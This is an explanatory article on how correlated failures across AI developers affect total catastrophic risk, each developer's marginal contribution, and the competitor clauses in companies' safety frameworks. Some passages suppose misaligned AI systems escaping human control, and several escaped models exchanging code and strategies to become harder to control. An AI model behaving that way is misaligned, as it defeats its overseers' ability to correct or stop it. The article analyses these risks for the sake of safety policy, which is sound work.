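# Correlated catastrophic risks across AI developers, and whether any one developer's contribution matters

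## Total risk, marginal contribution and the assumption of independence

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are building advanced AI systems. AI safety researchers study the chance that such a system will cause a catastrophe, such as a disaster that kills millions of people. A company can try to estimate that chance for its own systems, but the public bears the combined risk from all the companies. If five companies each run some risk of catastrophe, how large is the total risk, and how much of it does one company add?

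How much any one developer adds to the total risk depends on how far different developers' systems would fail for the same reasons. This is also relevant to a common defence of building risky AI, which is that one more developer makes little difference because others would cause the harm anyway.

### Terms

A developer has a catastrophic failure if its AI system causes a catastrophe, or would cause one by itself. If two systems fail together, each counts as a failure, even though only one catastrophe occurs. Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe across all developers. A developer's marginal contribution is total risk with that developer minus total risk without it. These probabilities must all refer to the same stated period, such as the next ten years.

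Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times the harm of that outcome, added up over all outcomes. A 10% chance of a million deaths and a 90% chance of none come to 100,000 expected deaths.

Two developers' risks are independent if learning that one system failed would not change the probability that the other fails. They are correlated if one system's failure makes the other's more likely, or is evidence that it is. Even when each developer's risk is tiny, the two can be so strongly correlated that if either system fails, the other is certain to fail too.

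### Five independent developers

Suppose that any one of several failures is enough to cause a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this type of model disjunctive. The catastrophe is then at least as likely as the most likely of those failures.

Let N be the number of developers and p the probability that any given one of them has a catastrophic failure. Each developer avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If the risks are independent, the probability that all N avoid it is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, and total risk is whatever remains:

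total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five developers at 10% each, the chance that all five avoid failure is 0.9^5, or 59.0%, so total risk is 41.0%. Adding the five risks would give 50%, which is too high because the sum counts a future with two failures twice. If the developers' risks differ, total risk is still one minus the product of their chances of avoiding failure.

One developer changes the outcome only if its own system fails and nobody else's does. For independent risks that gives:

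marginal contribution = p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Each of the five developers makes a marginal contribution of 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 6.6 percentage points, the difference between a total risk of 41.0% with five developers and 34.4% with four. This assumes that removing one developer does not change the risk from the other four, but real rivals might speed up or slow down when a competitor leaves.

The five marginal contributions add up to 32.8 points, about 8 short of the total. The other 8 points are the probability that two or more systems fail, in which case removing any single developer would not have prevented the catastrophe. So even when the risks are independent, marginal contributions cannot be used to divide the total risk among the developers.

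### Limits that hold under any dependence

The formulas that assume independence are convenient, and risk analysts have long tended to use them without checking that they apply. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call the idea that analysts may ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of their field. One remedy they describe is to calculate the limits that hold whatever the dependence is, which they credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with finding in 1935.

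Total risk is at least as high as the riskiest developer's own risk, because a catastrophe happens whenever that developer's system fails. It is at most the sum of all the developers' risks, or 100% if the sum is higher, because adding the risks counts every catastrophe at least once. For five developers at 10% each, total risk is therefore between 10% and 50%. It is 10% if the five systems can only fail together, and 50% if no two of them can both fail.

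Ferson and colleagues represent two events as shapes inside a square of area one, where the area of each shape is the probability of that event. The shapes cover 29% and 22% of the square. Moving them changes how much they overlap but not the probability of either event. If the smaller shape lies inside the larger, the chance that at least one event happens is 29%. If the shapes don't overlap, it is 51%, and if they overlap by the amount that independence requires, it is 44.6%.

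That last figure is closer to the ceiling than to the floor, and for small risks the total under independence is almost at the ceiling. If five independent developers each pose a 0.1% risk, the total risk is 0.499%, against a ceiling of 0.5% and a floor of 0.1%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence here can underestimate total risk only very slightly, but may overestimate it almost fivefold.

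### The two-state model

There are good reasons to doubt that the risks from different AI developers are independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that models often have much in common even when each company trains its own from scratch. They use the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Their training data overlap because developers draw on the same public archives of web pages. Developers also refine them with similar methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training.

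Some of this likeness already shows in behaviour. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 forecasting questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models which look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. The number of companies may therefore overstate the number of separate chances of failure, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues for collections of models from different providers.

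A simple model illustrates how this similarity affects total risk. Suppose all five developers share a technology that is either safe or unsafe, and nobody yet knows which. It is unsafe with probability q = 10%, in which case each developer's system fails with probability 91%. If it is safe, each system fails with probability 1%. Given the state of the technology, the systems fail independently of one another.

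Each developer's own risk has not moved from the earlier example:

0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.10

One failure now provides much more information about the others. If one developer's system fails, the probability that the technology is unsafe rises from 10% to 91%, and the probability that a second developer's system fails rises from 10% to 82.9%. If the first system does not fail, the probability that the second fails drops to 1.9%.

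The correlation coefficient is the usual measure of such a link. It is 0 for independent events and 1 for events of equal probability that always happen together. For two developers with the same risk p, it equals (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the probability that both fail. Here p is 0.10 and q is 0.10 × 0.91² + 0.90 × 0.01², or 8.29%, so the coefficient is (0.0829 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.81.

If the technology is unsafe, at least one of five systems is almost certain to fail. If it is safe, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two states, 10% and 90%, gives a total risk of 14.4%, roughly a third of the independent figure. The marginal contribution shrinks by an even larger factor.

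| How the five failures depend on each other | Chance that a second developer fails, given that one has | Correlation between two developers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail or none does | 100% | 1 | 10.0% |
| Two-state model | 82.9% | 0.81 | 14.4% |
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 41.0% |
| No two ever fail together | 0% | −0.11 | 50.0% |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that the shared technology is unsafe, and 0.81 is close to the forecasting correlations only by coincidence, since wrong forecasts are very different from catastrophes. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. Halving the probability of the unsafe state to 5%, while raising the failure rate in the safe state to about 5.7% to keep each developer's own risk at 10%, gives a total risk of 29.3%.

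The correlation also does not determine total risk by itself. Suppose there is an 81% chance that a single draw, with a 10% chance of failure, determines the outcome for all five systems, and that otherwise the five fail independently. Each developer still has a 10% risk and each pair still has a correlation of 0.81, but total risk is 15.9%. The difference in total risk is modest here, but it illustrates a warning from Ferson and colleagues that a correlation coefficient alone gives rather little information about how two quantities depend on each other.

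If each developer's own risk is held at 10%, correlation makes the total risk smaller, even though people usually bring up correlated risks as bad news. Correlation concentrates the same failures in fewer possible futures, so more futures have no failures. A discovery that made the unsafe state more likely would instead raise every developer's own risk, and total risk with it.

The effect of correlation also reverses, raising the risk, when harm requires several things to fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows this for layers of protection. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together in one in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases when their failures are perfectly correlated.

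The average number of catastrophic failures among the five developers is always 0.5, because averages add up regardless of correlation. If each failure killed a separate million people, expected deaths would therefore be 500,000 in every row of the table. But if the first failure killed a million people and later ones killed no one else, expected deaths would be about 410,000 with independent risks and 144,000 in the two-state model. So correlation reduces expected harm only to the extent that later failures would add less harm than the first.

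### A shared cause and a shared uncertainty

Nuclear engineers learned decades ago to distinguish two sources of correlated failures. One is a physical cause that disables several components at once. Ferson and colleagues give fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a common manufacturing history as examples, and cite an older handbook's finding that such common-cause failures can often outweigh random breakdowns. The counterpart in AI would be a component that several developers rely on, such as software or a dataset, with a hidden defect that disables all their safeguards on the same day.

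Failures can also be correlated because of what people do not know. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives an example in the notebook entry *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012). A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time, so the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. No toss influences the next, but a first toss of heads makes the 75% coin three times as likely as the other, which raises the chance of heads on the second toss to 62.5%. The dependence comes entirely from not knowing which coin it is, so the tosses are independent for an observer who knows.

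The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when engineers estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so that any error affects all the estimates. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, states that modeling common-cause failures does not account for this correlation. A common-cause group might contain all the pumps of one system in a plant, while the group that shares an uncertain failure rate might include every pump of that type on the site, even pumps too far apart for a single fire or flood to reach them all.

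Five AI companies could likewise have separate buildings, staff and computers, with no way for an accident to spread between them, and still run correlated risks. Their risks would be correlated if they all used the same training methods and nobody knew whether those methods produce systems that behave safely once they are very capable. Shalizi also explains why a model with an unknown state is less arbitrary than it looks. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who thinks the order of an infinite series of cases carries no information must treat the cases as independent draws at some unknown rate. The two-state model is a simple version in which the rate is either 91% or 1%. With only five developers, the theorem holds only approximately.

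The arithmetic of the two-state model is the same whether the unsafe state represents a defective shared component or an unwelcome answer to an open scientific question, but the practical response differs. A developer can escape the risk from a defective component by replacing it, whereas uncertainty about a fact calls for research. That research would reveal either that catastrophe is nearly certain if all five developers carry on or that total risk is 4.9%. The 14.4% figure is a weighted average of those two possibilities.

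Three views of a developer's contribution start from this arithmetic. The first is that each additional developer adds to the danger because it might cause a failure that nobody else would have. The second is that one developer adds little because, in most futures where its system fails, others would cause the harm anyway. The third is that a developer matters because its choices can affect the technology all developers share, and so change how likely everyone's systems are to be unsafe.

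## The view that each additional developer adds to the danger

One argument for this view compares AI companies with virus laboratories. Suppose a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its director learns that another laboratory is equally careless. Almost nobody would think this justifies the first laboratory's conduct. Yet an AI company relies on much the same justification if it considers only its marginal risk, meaning how much its own model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

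The arithmetic supports the intuition. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99%. Without the first laboratory, it would be 1%. The first laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, almost the same as the 1 point it would add if the other laboratory did not exist.

People who hold this view mainly object to using marginal risk as a rule for the whole industry, and less to any one person's reasons for working at an AI company. Even if every company followed the rule, the total risk could still be one that nobody would accept. They would prefer developers to agree not to build systems that pose such a risk.

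### The dispute over real virus laboratories

Virologists have argued over a similar question. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory experimented on the H5N1 bird flu virus, calculated that an infection would escape from the laboratory about once in a million years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, replied that this estimate was probably far too low and that what matters to the public is the chance of an escape from any of the laboratories doing such work.

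Klotz used the formula for independent risks, counting each year at each laboratory as one chance of an escape. US government records of laboratory infections suggested a risk of 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, a single laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape over ten years, and 30 laboratories have a 45% chance of at least one. Closing any one of the 30 would lower the total only to 44%, so each director could truthfully say that closing their own laboratory would make little difference.

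Klotz also converted the risk into expected deaths, using Fouchier's own very low estimate. At that level of risk, thirty laboratories together would have a 0.03% chance of an escape in ten years. If one escape in ten leads to a pandemic, and a pandemic kills 140 million people, the expected number of deaths is 4,200, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year. With the 0.2% risk from government records, the same method gives about 21,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

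The least reliable part of such calculations is the probability they use. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, describes very different estimates of the chance that such work causes a pandemic. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby put it at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year, while Fouchier arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. Those estimates at least drew on records of real accidents, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

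It is still common to count only the risk from one's own laboratory. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* that regulators, funders and laboratory managers do not always pay enough attention to the risk to society as a whole. The number of laboratories is also growing. In 2023, 51 were operating at the highest biosafety level, three more were under construction and another 15 were planned.

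### Few developers, many small steps

Between three and ten companies are building frontier AI, depending on how one counts. If they contribute equally, each developer's share of the danger is between a tenth and a third. Supporters of this view say that even a tenth is far too much to dismiss when the danger is human extinction. If the total risk were 10%, each developer's share would still be at least 1%.

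When total risk is low, each developer's marginal contribution is close to an equal share of the total, but the gap widens as the total rises. If independent risks produce a total of 10%, each developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 points when there are three developers and 0.95 points when there are ten. If five developers' independent risks produce a total of 90%, each developer's marginal contribution is only 5.8 points, about a fifteenth of the total rather than a fifth.

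A company can also make its marginal risk look smaller by dividing the same progress into smaller releases. Suppose it refuses to release any model that adds more than 0.5 points of risk. It could not release a model that adds one point, but it could add the same point in the same time through ten upgrades of 0.1 points each. A limit on the total risk added per year would address this because it would apply to the ten upgrades combined.

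Even a yearly limit would not account for the risk from other companies. If ten companies each add an independent 1% risk in a month, the total risk for that month is 9.6%. If they each do this every month for a year, the total reaches 70%.

Some companies' published safety frameworks leave room for relaxing a safeguard when a rival's is weaker. Each company might reasonably judge that its own relaxation adds little risk, and the total risk might rise without anyone noticing. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

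The brief's comparison with other industries is more mixed. Nuclear and transport regulators do use marginal risk, and one European transport principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than existing ones. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, biosecurity experts sometimes treat the extra risk from one more as fairly low. This counts against the virus comparison, although biosecurity has much stricter oversight than frontier AI.

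### Draws from an urn

Aaron Scher made a related argument in an online discussion about whether to merge AI projects. He compared building a powerful AI system to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned systems, which do what people intend, and misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws. If one misaligned system can do more damage than aligned systems can prevent, the best policy is to raise the share of aligned systems in the urn and draw from it as rarely as possible.

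Scher gives 5% as an example of the risk that one draw produces a misaligned system. If the draws are independent, the risk of at least one misaligned system is 14.3% after three draws and 40.1% after ten, and it exceeds 50% after 14.

The urn argument differs from the unilateralist's curse, a better-known problem in which several people can each take a risky action and the most optimistic of them goes ahead. The curse depends on people disagreeing about the risk. In the urn argument, the danger grows with the number of projects even if everyone agrees that each draw carries a 5% risk.

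Scher applies similar arithmetic to theft. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single merged project. With three separate projects, they would have to divide their effort, which might lower their chance against each one to 33%. But their chance of stealing at least one model would be 70%, so the public would be less safe even though each project would be safer than the merged one.

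Williams and colleagues make the same point about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, two such models could double that probability. The combined probability is 1.99% if the risks are independent, but it stays at 1% if people would lose control of both models under exactly the same circumstances.

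The effect of additional draws therefore depends on how strongly the draws are correlated, and Scher describes them as only "somewhat independent". In the two-state model, one draw carries a 10% risk and five carry 14.4%, so the last four add 4.4 percentage points. If the draws were independent, those four would add 31.

### Harms that add up

When each failure does its own separate harm, the view is exactly right, however strongly the failures are correlated. Take two developers, A and B, with risks p_A and p_B, whose failures would do harm h_A and h_B. Let r be the probability that both fail. Then A fails alone with probability p_A − r, and B fails alone with probability p_B − r. Expected harm is:

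(p_A − r)h_A + (p_B − r)h_B + r(h_A + h_B) = p_A h_A + p_B h_B

The r terms cancel, so the chance of a joint failure makes no difference. The same steps work for any number of developers. The only condition is that A's failure does the same amount of extra harm whether or not B also fails.

Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people, and no two would harm the same person. The table compares independent failures with failures that always happen together.

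| People harmed | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if all fail or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 10% |
| **Expected number** | **500** | **500** |

Removing one developer lowers the expected number by 100 in both cases. The five contributions add up to the total of 500, so here it makes sense to divide that total among the developers.

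Correlation still makes the worst outcomes worse, which matters to anyone who has to pay for them. The Tom's Hardware article *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* cites Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon. Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a fault in a model that many companies use.

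Some harms from today's chatbots add up in this way. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and help with suicide attempts as accidents that probably increase with the number of users. If a company weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so, it exposes its own users to these harms, in addition to the rival's users who were already exposed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that rate to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. This figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

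Suppose a second company has 100 million weekly users and the same rate of distress, so that 150,000 of them are in distress each week. If weaker safeguards raised the share of these people who receive a harmful answer from 1% to 2%, another 1,500 people would receive one each week. A rival's equally weak safeguards would not reduce that number. The main exception is people who would otherwise have gone to the rival and received the same harmful answer there.

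### One catastrophe that ends everything

Human extinction can happen only once, so its harms cannot add up like this. Supporters of the view accept that, for extinction, dividing total risk by the number of developers overstates what one developer adds, for two reasons. The first is overdetermination, where a harm has several causes and each would have been enough. If two AI systems escape human control and either would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. The second reason is that developers use similar technology, so their systems may all turn out safe or unsafe together.

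Supporters also argue that the simple division is more accurate when the risks are small, but this solves the problem of overdetermination only if the risks are independent. In the two-state model, one developer's marginal contribution is 0.87 percentage points of a total risk of 14.4%, or about a seventeenth. If the unsafe state had a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, and each developer's own risk were also 0.1%, the marginal contribution would still be only about a sixteenth of the total, assuming the same 91% failure rate in the unsafe state.

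Many catastrophes would fall somewhere between separate accidents and extinction. A second pandemic, for example, would kill more people, but perhaps fewer than the first if countries were already taking precautions. Let h be the harm from the first failure and s the harm from each later one as a fraction of h. A developer with risk p and marginal contribution m adds the full h when nobody else fails, which has probability m. It adds only s × h when somebody else fails too, which has probability p − m. So:

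contribution to expected harm = h × [m + s(p − m)]

The next table applies this to one of five developers, each with a 10% risk, when the first failure would kill a million people.

| Deaths from each later failure | Expected deaths one developer adds, independent risks | Expected deaths one developer adds, two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 83,000 | 54,000 |
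| None | 66,000 | 8,700 |

The developer's contribution falls as later failures do less extra harm, and it falls much faster when the risks are correlated. But even if later failures would kill only half as many people, a developer in the two-state model still adds more than half of what it would add under the plain sum.

Adding up the developers' separate risks can also underestimate the total. More developers may compete more fiercely, leading all of them to take more risks. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. Suppose each of two models has a 5% chance of escaping, and a single escaped model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each model alone then poses a 1% risk. If two escaped models would always cause a catastrophe together, and the escapes are independent,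 the total risk is 2.15%, so the second model adds 1.15 percentage points. If the two models always escape together, the total risk is 5%, and the second model adds 4 percentage points.

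## The view that one developer adds little because others would cause the harm anyway

The people who run an AI company control only what that company does, so they can ask what would happen if it stopped and its rivals continued. If five companies together would probably cause a catastrophe, and four of them still probably would, closing the fifth achieves little. People can accept this argument without believing that AI is safe. A company's own system seems to make less difference the more dangerous the company thinks its rivals' systems are.

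### Overdetermination and replacement

The argument takes two forms. One is overdetermination, as when two systems escape and either alone would have killed everyone. The other is replacement, as when only one system escapes but a rival was three months from finishing an equally dangerous one. Without the first developer, the same catastrophe would have happened three months later.

With about eight billion people alive, those three months amount to two billion years of life, and they give researchers and governments more time to prevent the second catastrophe. Measuring a developer's marginal contribution over ten years leaves out this benefit, because a catastrophe delayed from March to June still falls within the ten years.

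The delay might well be short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

Assessing overdetermination requires evidence of how likely the systems are to fail together, while assessing replacement requires evidence of what rivals would have done if one company had never built its system, including whether they would have finished theirs.

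### A race between three developers

A simple model of a race shows how replacement works. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of aligning its system by the time it is built, and all three are equally likely to build one first. If the first system is aligned, it prevents later misaligned systems from doing harm; otherwise, everyone dies.

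The chance that at least one of the three developers builds such a system is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. The first system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, so the chance of extinction is 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance of extinction is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share of the total.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds a dangerous system | Chance of extinction | Points added by the last developer |
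|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The first developer accounts for most of the risk, but none of the three companies has to count itself as the first. Each can take the other two as given and conclude that it adds only 2.88 percentage points, although the three together create a risk of 89.28%.

The 2.88 points are also the 5.57 points of risk that a developer adds minus the 2.69 points it removes. There is a 29.8% chance that a given developer's system is the one that kills everyone, but in 81% of those cases a rival's system would have done so later. The remaining cases add the 5.57 points. The developer removes 2.69 points because it might build an aligned system first and so prevent a rival's catastrophe.

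The result depends heavily on how likely the rivals are to build a dangerous system. If each developer's chance of doing so were 20% instead of 80%, the total risk would be 43.9%, and the third developer would add 11.5 percentage points of that, more than a quarter.

Even if alignment were perfectly correlated, so that the developers' systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of extinction would still be 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, because only the first system affects the outcome.

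### How correlation strengthens the argument

Correlation matters much more when any one failure is enough, as in the running example of five developers with a 10% risk each. One developer's marginal contribution is 6.6 points if the risks are independent. In the two-state model, it is:

0.10 × 0.91 × 0.09^4 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 = 0.87 percentage points

The first term covers the unsafe state, where the developer's system fails with probability 91% but the chance that all four others avoid failure is only about one in 15,000. This term adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Almost all of the 0.87 percentage points come from the safe state, where failures are rare and, when one system fails, the other four usually don't.

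Of the developer's own 10% risk, 9.1 percentage points come from the unsafe state, where another developer would almost certainly have caused the catastrophe anyway. So about nine-tenths of its own risk adds almost nothing to total risk.

| How the five failures depend on each other | Chance that nobody else fails, given that one developer has | That developer's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
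| All fail or none does | 0% | 0 points |
| Two-state model | 8.7% | 0.87 points |
| Independent | 65.6% | 6.6 points |
| No two ever fail together | 100% | 10 points |

On its own terms, the argument gets stronger as the risks become more correlated. A company that discovers its rivals use the same flawed training method learns that its own system is more dangerous than it thought, and also that stopping alone would probably not prevent the catastrophe.

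The size of the effect depends on how much of the risk is shared. In the variant where the unsafe state has a probability of 5% and each developer's own risk stays at 10%, the marginal contribution is 4.3 percentage points. A company would therefore need a good estimate of the shared risk before it could claim that its own part is negligible, and nobody has one.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that the first failure causes all the harm and later failures add none. This is reasonable for extinction but a poor assumption for harms that add up, where one developer can add a great deal even if the risks are strongly correlated.

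The argument also assumes that rivals' risks stay the same whatever the developer does. If one of five independent developers, each with a 10% risk, left and the other four's risks did not change, total risk would fall by 6.6 percentage points. If the other four became slightly more careful and cut their risks to 9% each, it would fall by 9.5 points. If they rushed to win the departing developer's customers and their risks rose to 12.3% each, total risk would stay about the same.

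Finally, this result holds only if the probability that the shared technology is unsafe is 10% whether or not the developer takes part. The 0.87 points therefore exclude any effect the developer has on the methods everyone uses.

### The case for taking part

Some people go further and argue that a careful developer makes the world safer by taking part, because it may displace a careless one. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

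The race model can support this. Suppose two careless developers each have a 10% chance of aligning their systems, and a third enters with a 50% chance. The third finishes first about a third of the time, and its entry lowers the chance of extinction from 86.4% to 76.1%. Its entry reduces the chance of extinction only if it has at least an 18.7% chance of alignment, nearly twice that of its rivals, because another developer also makes it more likely that someone builds a dangerous system.

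But these figures assume that a careful developer can succeed where others fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no existing method can align such a powerful system, however careful its developer. In the other 20% of cases, the two careless developers succeed half the time, so their overall chance is still 10%. A third developer that never makes an avoidable mistake now succeeds only 20% of the time, and its entry lowers the chance of extinction only from 86.4% to 86.0%.

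The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose a careful developer replaces one of the five and has half its chance of failure. If the risks are independent, total risk falls from 41.0% to 37.7%. In the two-state model, where the careful developer has half the chance of failure in both states, total risk falls only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Even a developer whose system could never fail would lower total risk in that model by just 0.87 percentage points.

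A company that says its system adds little danger because most of the risk is shared has trouble also claiming that its own care prevents much harm. The company can still claim to do a lot of good if it makes other developers' systems safer or if its aligned system would contain their misaligned ones.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, mainly by influencing other companies. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff can push them to match its practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always become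 more interested in that practice.

Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including one about its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If two companies both believe that, each has a reason to go faster than the other.

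### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Several companies have built the argument into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of the frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared the company's risk with that of competitors' models.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower them if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The policy's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would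 then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that it might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It had removed an earlier line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta used a stricter test of causation, under which a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither would count as critical, because neither would be essential.

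Microsoft and Amazon were less explicit. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models.

OpenAI set out the most detailed conditions, in a section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the company would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to:

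- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can go in one step, although a rival with a similar rule might later respond to OpenAI's change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

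### Checking that a rival is really less safe

Williams and colleagues divide the necessary judgement into three steps and find serious problems with each. The company must show that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weaker safeguards on the company's own model would not meaningfully raise total risk.

Companies have trouble judging even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that exaggerate what the model can do or that use different methods. OpenAI has proposed basing common capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια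 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, and different techniques can give equivalent protection. A company that overlooks a rival's safeguards might weaken its own in response to a nonexistent danger. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI would have needed that information to use its competitor clause.

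To judge its effect on total risk, a company also has to decide how large an increase would matter. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined limit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has judged an increase correctly.

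The argument looks most plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company's refusal to help may seem pointless. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

| Condition | Why it might not hold | Williams and colleagues' judgement |
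|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's risky model | They may not realise that a model can already help them | Questionable |
| They can easily switch to it | It may need more computing power or technical skill | Questionable |
| Using both models gives them no extra help | The models may have different strengths that attackers can combine | Unlikely |

Suppose 100 users of one company's model want to misuse it, but its safeguards stop them. A rival's model would help them, but only 60 know about it, and only 80% of those could switch to it, so 48 people can get help from the rival. If the first company removed its safeguards, another 52 could get help, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

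### The clauses in force in December 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not be certain that its models were safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

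The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It no longer contains the 2025 clause on lowering required safeguards, but the reasoning behind that clause now shapes the whole policy. Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do, and separately recommends stricter industry-wide measures that it will not commit to following alone.

Anthropic has also added rules for using the argument. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on its own small share to justify going ahead, it must publish:

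- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

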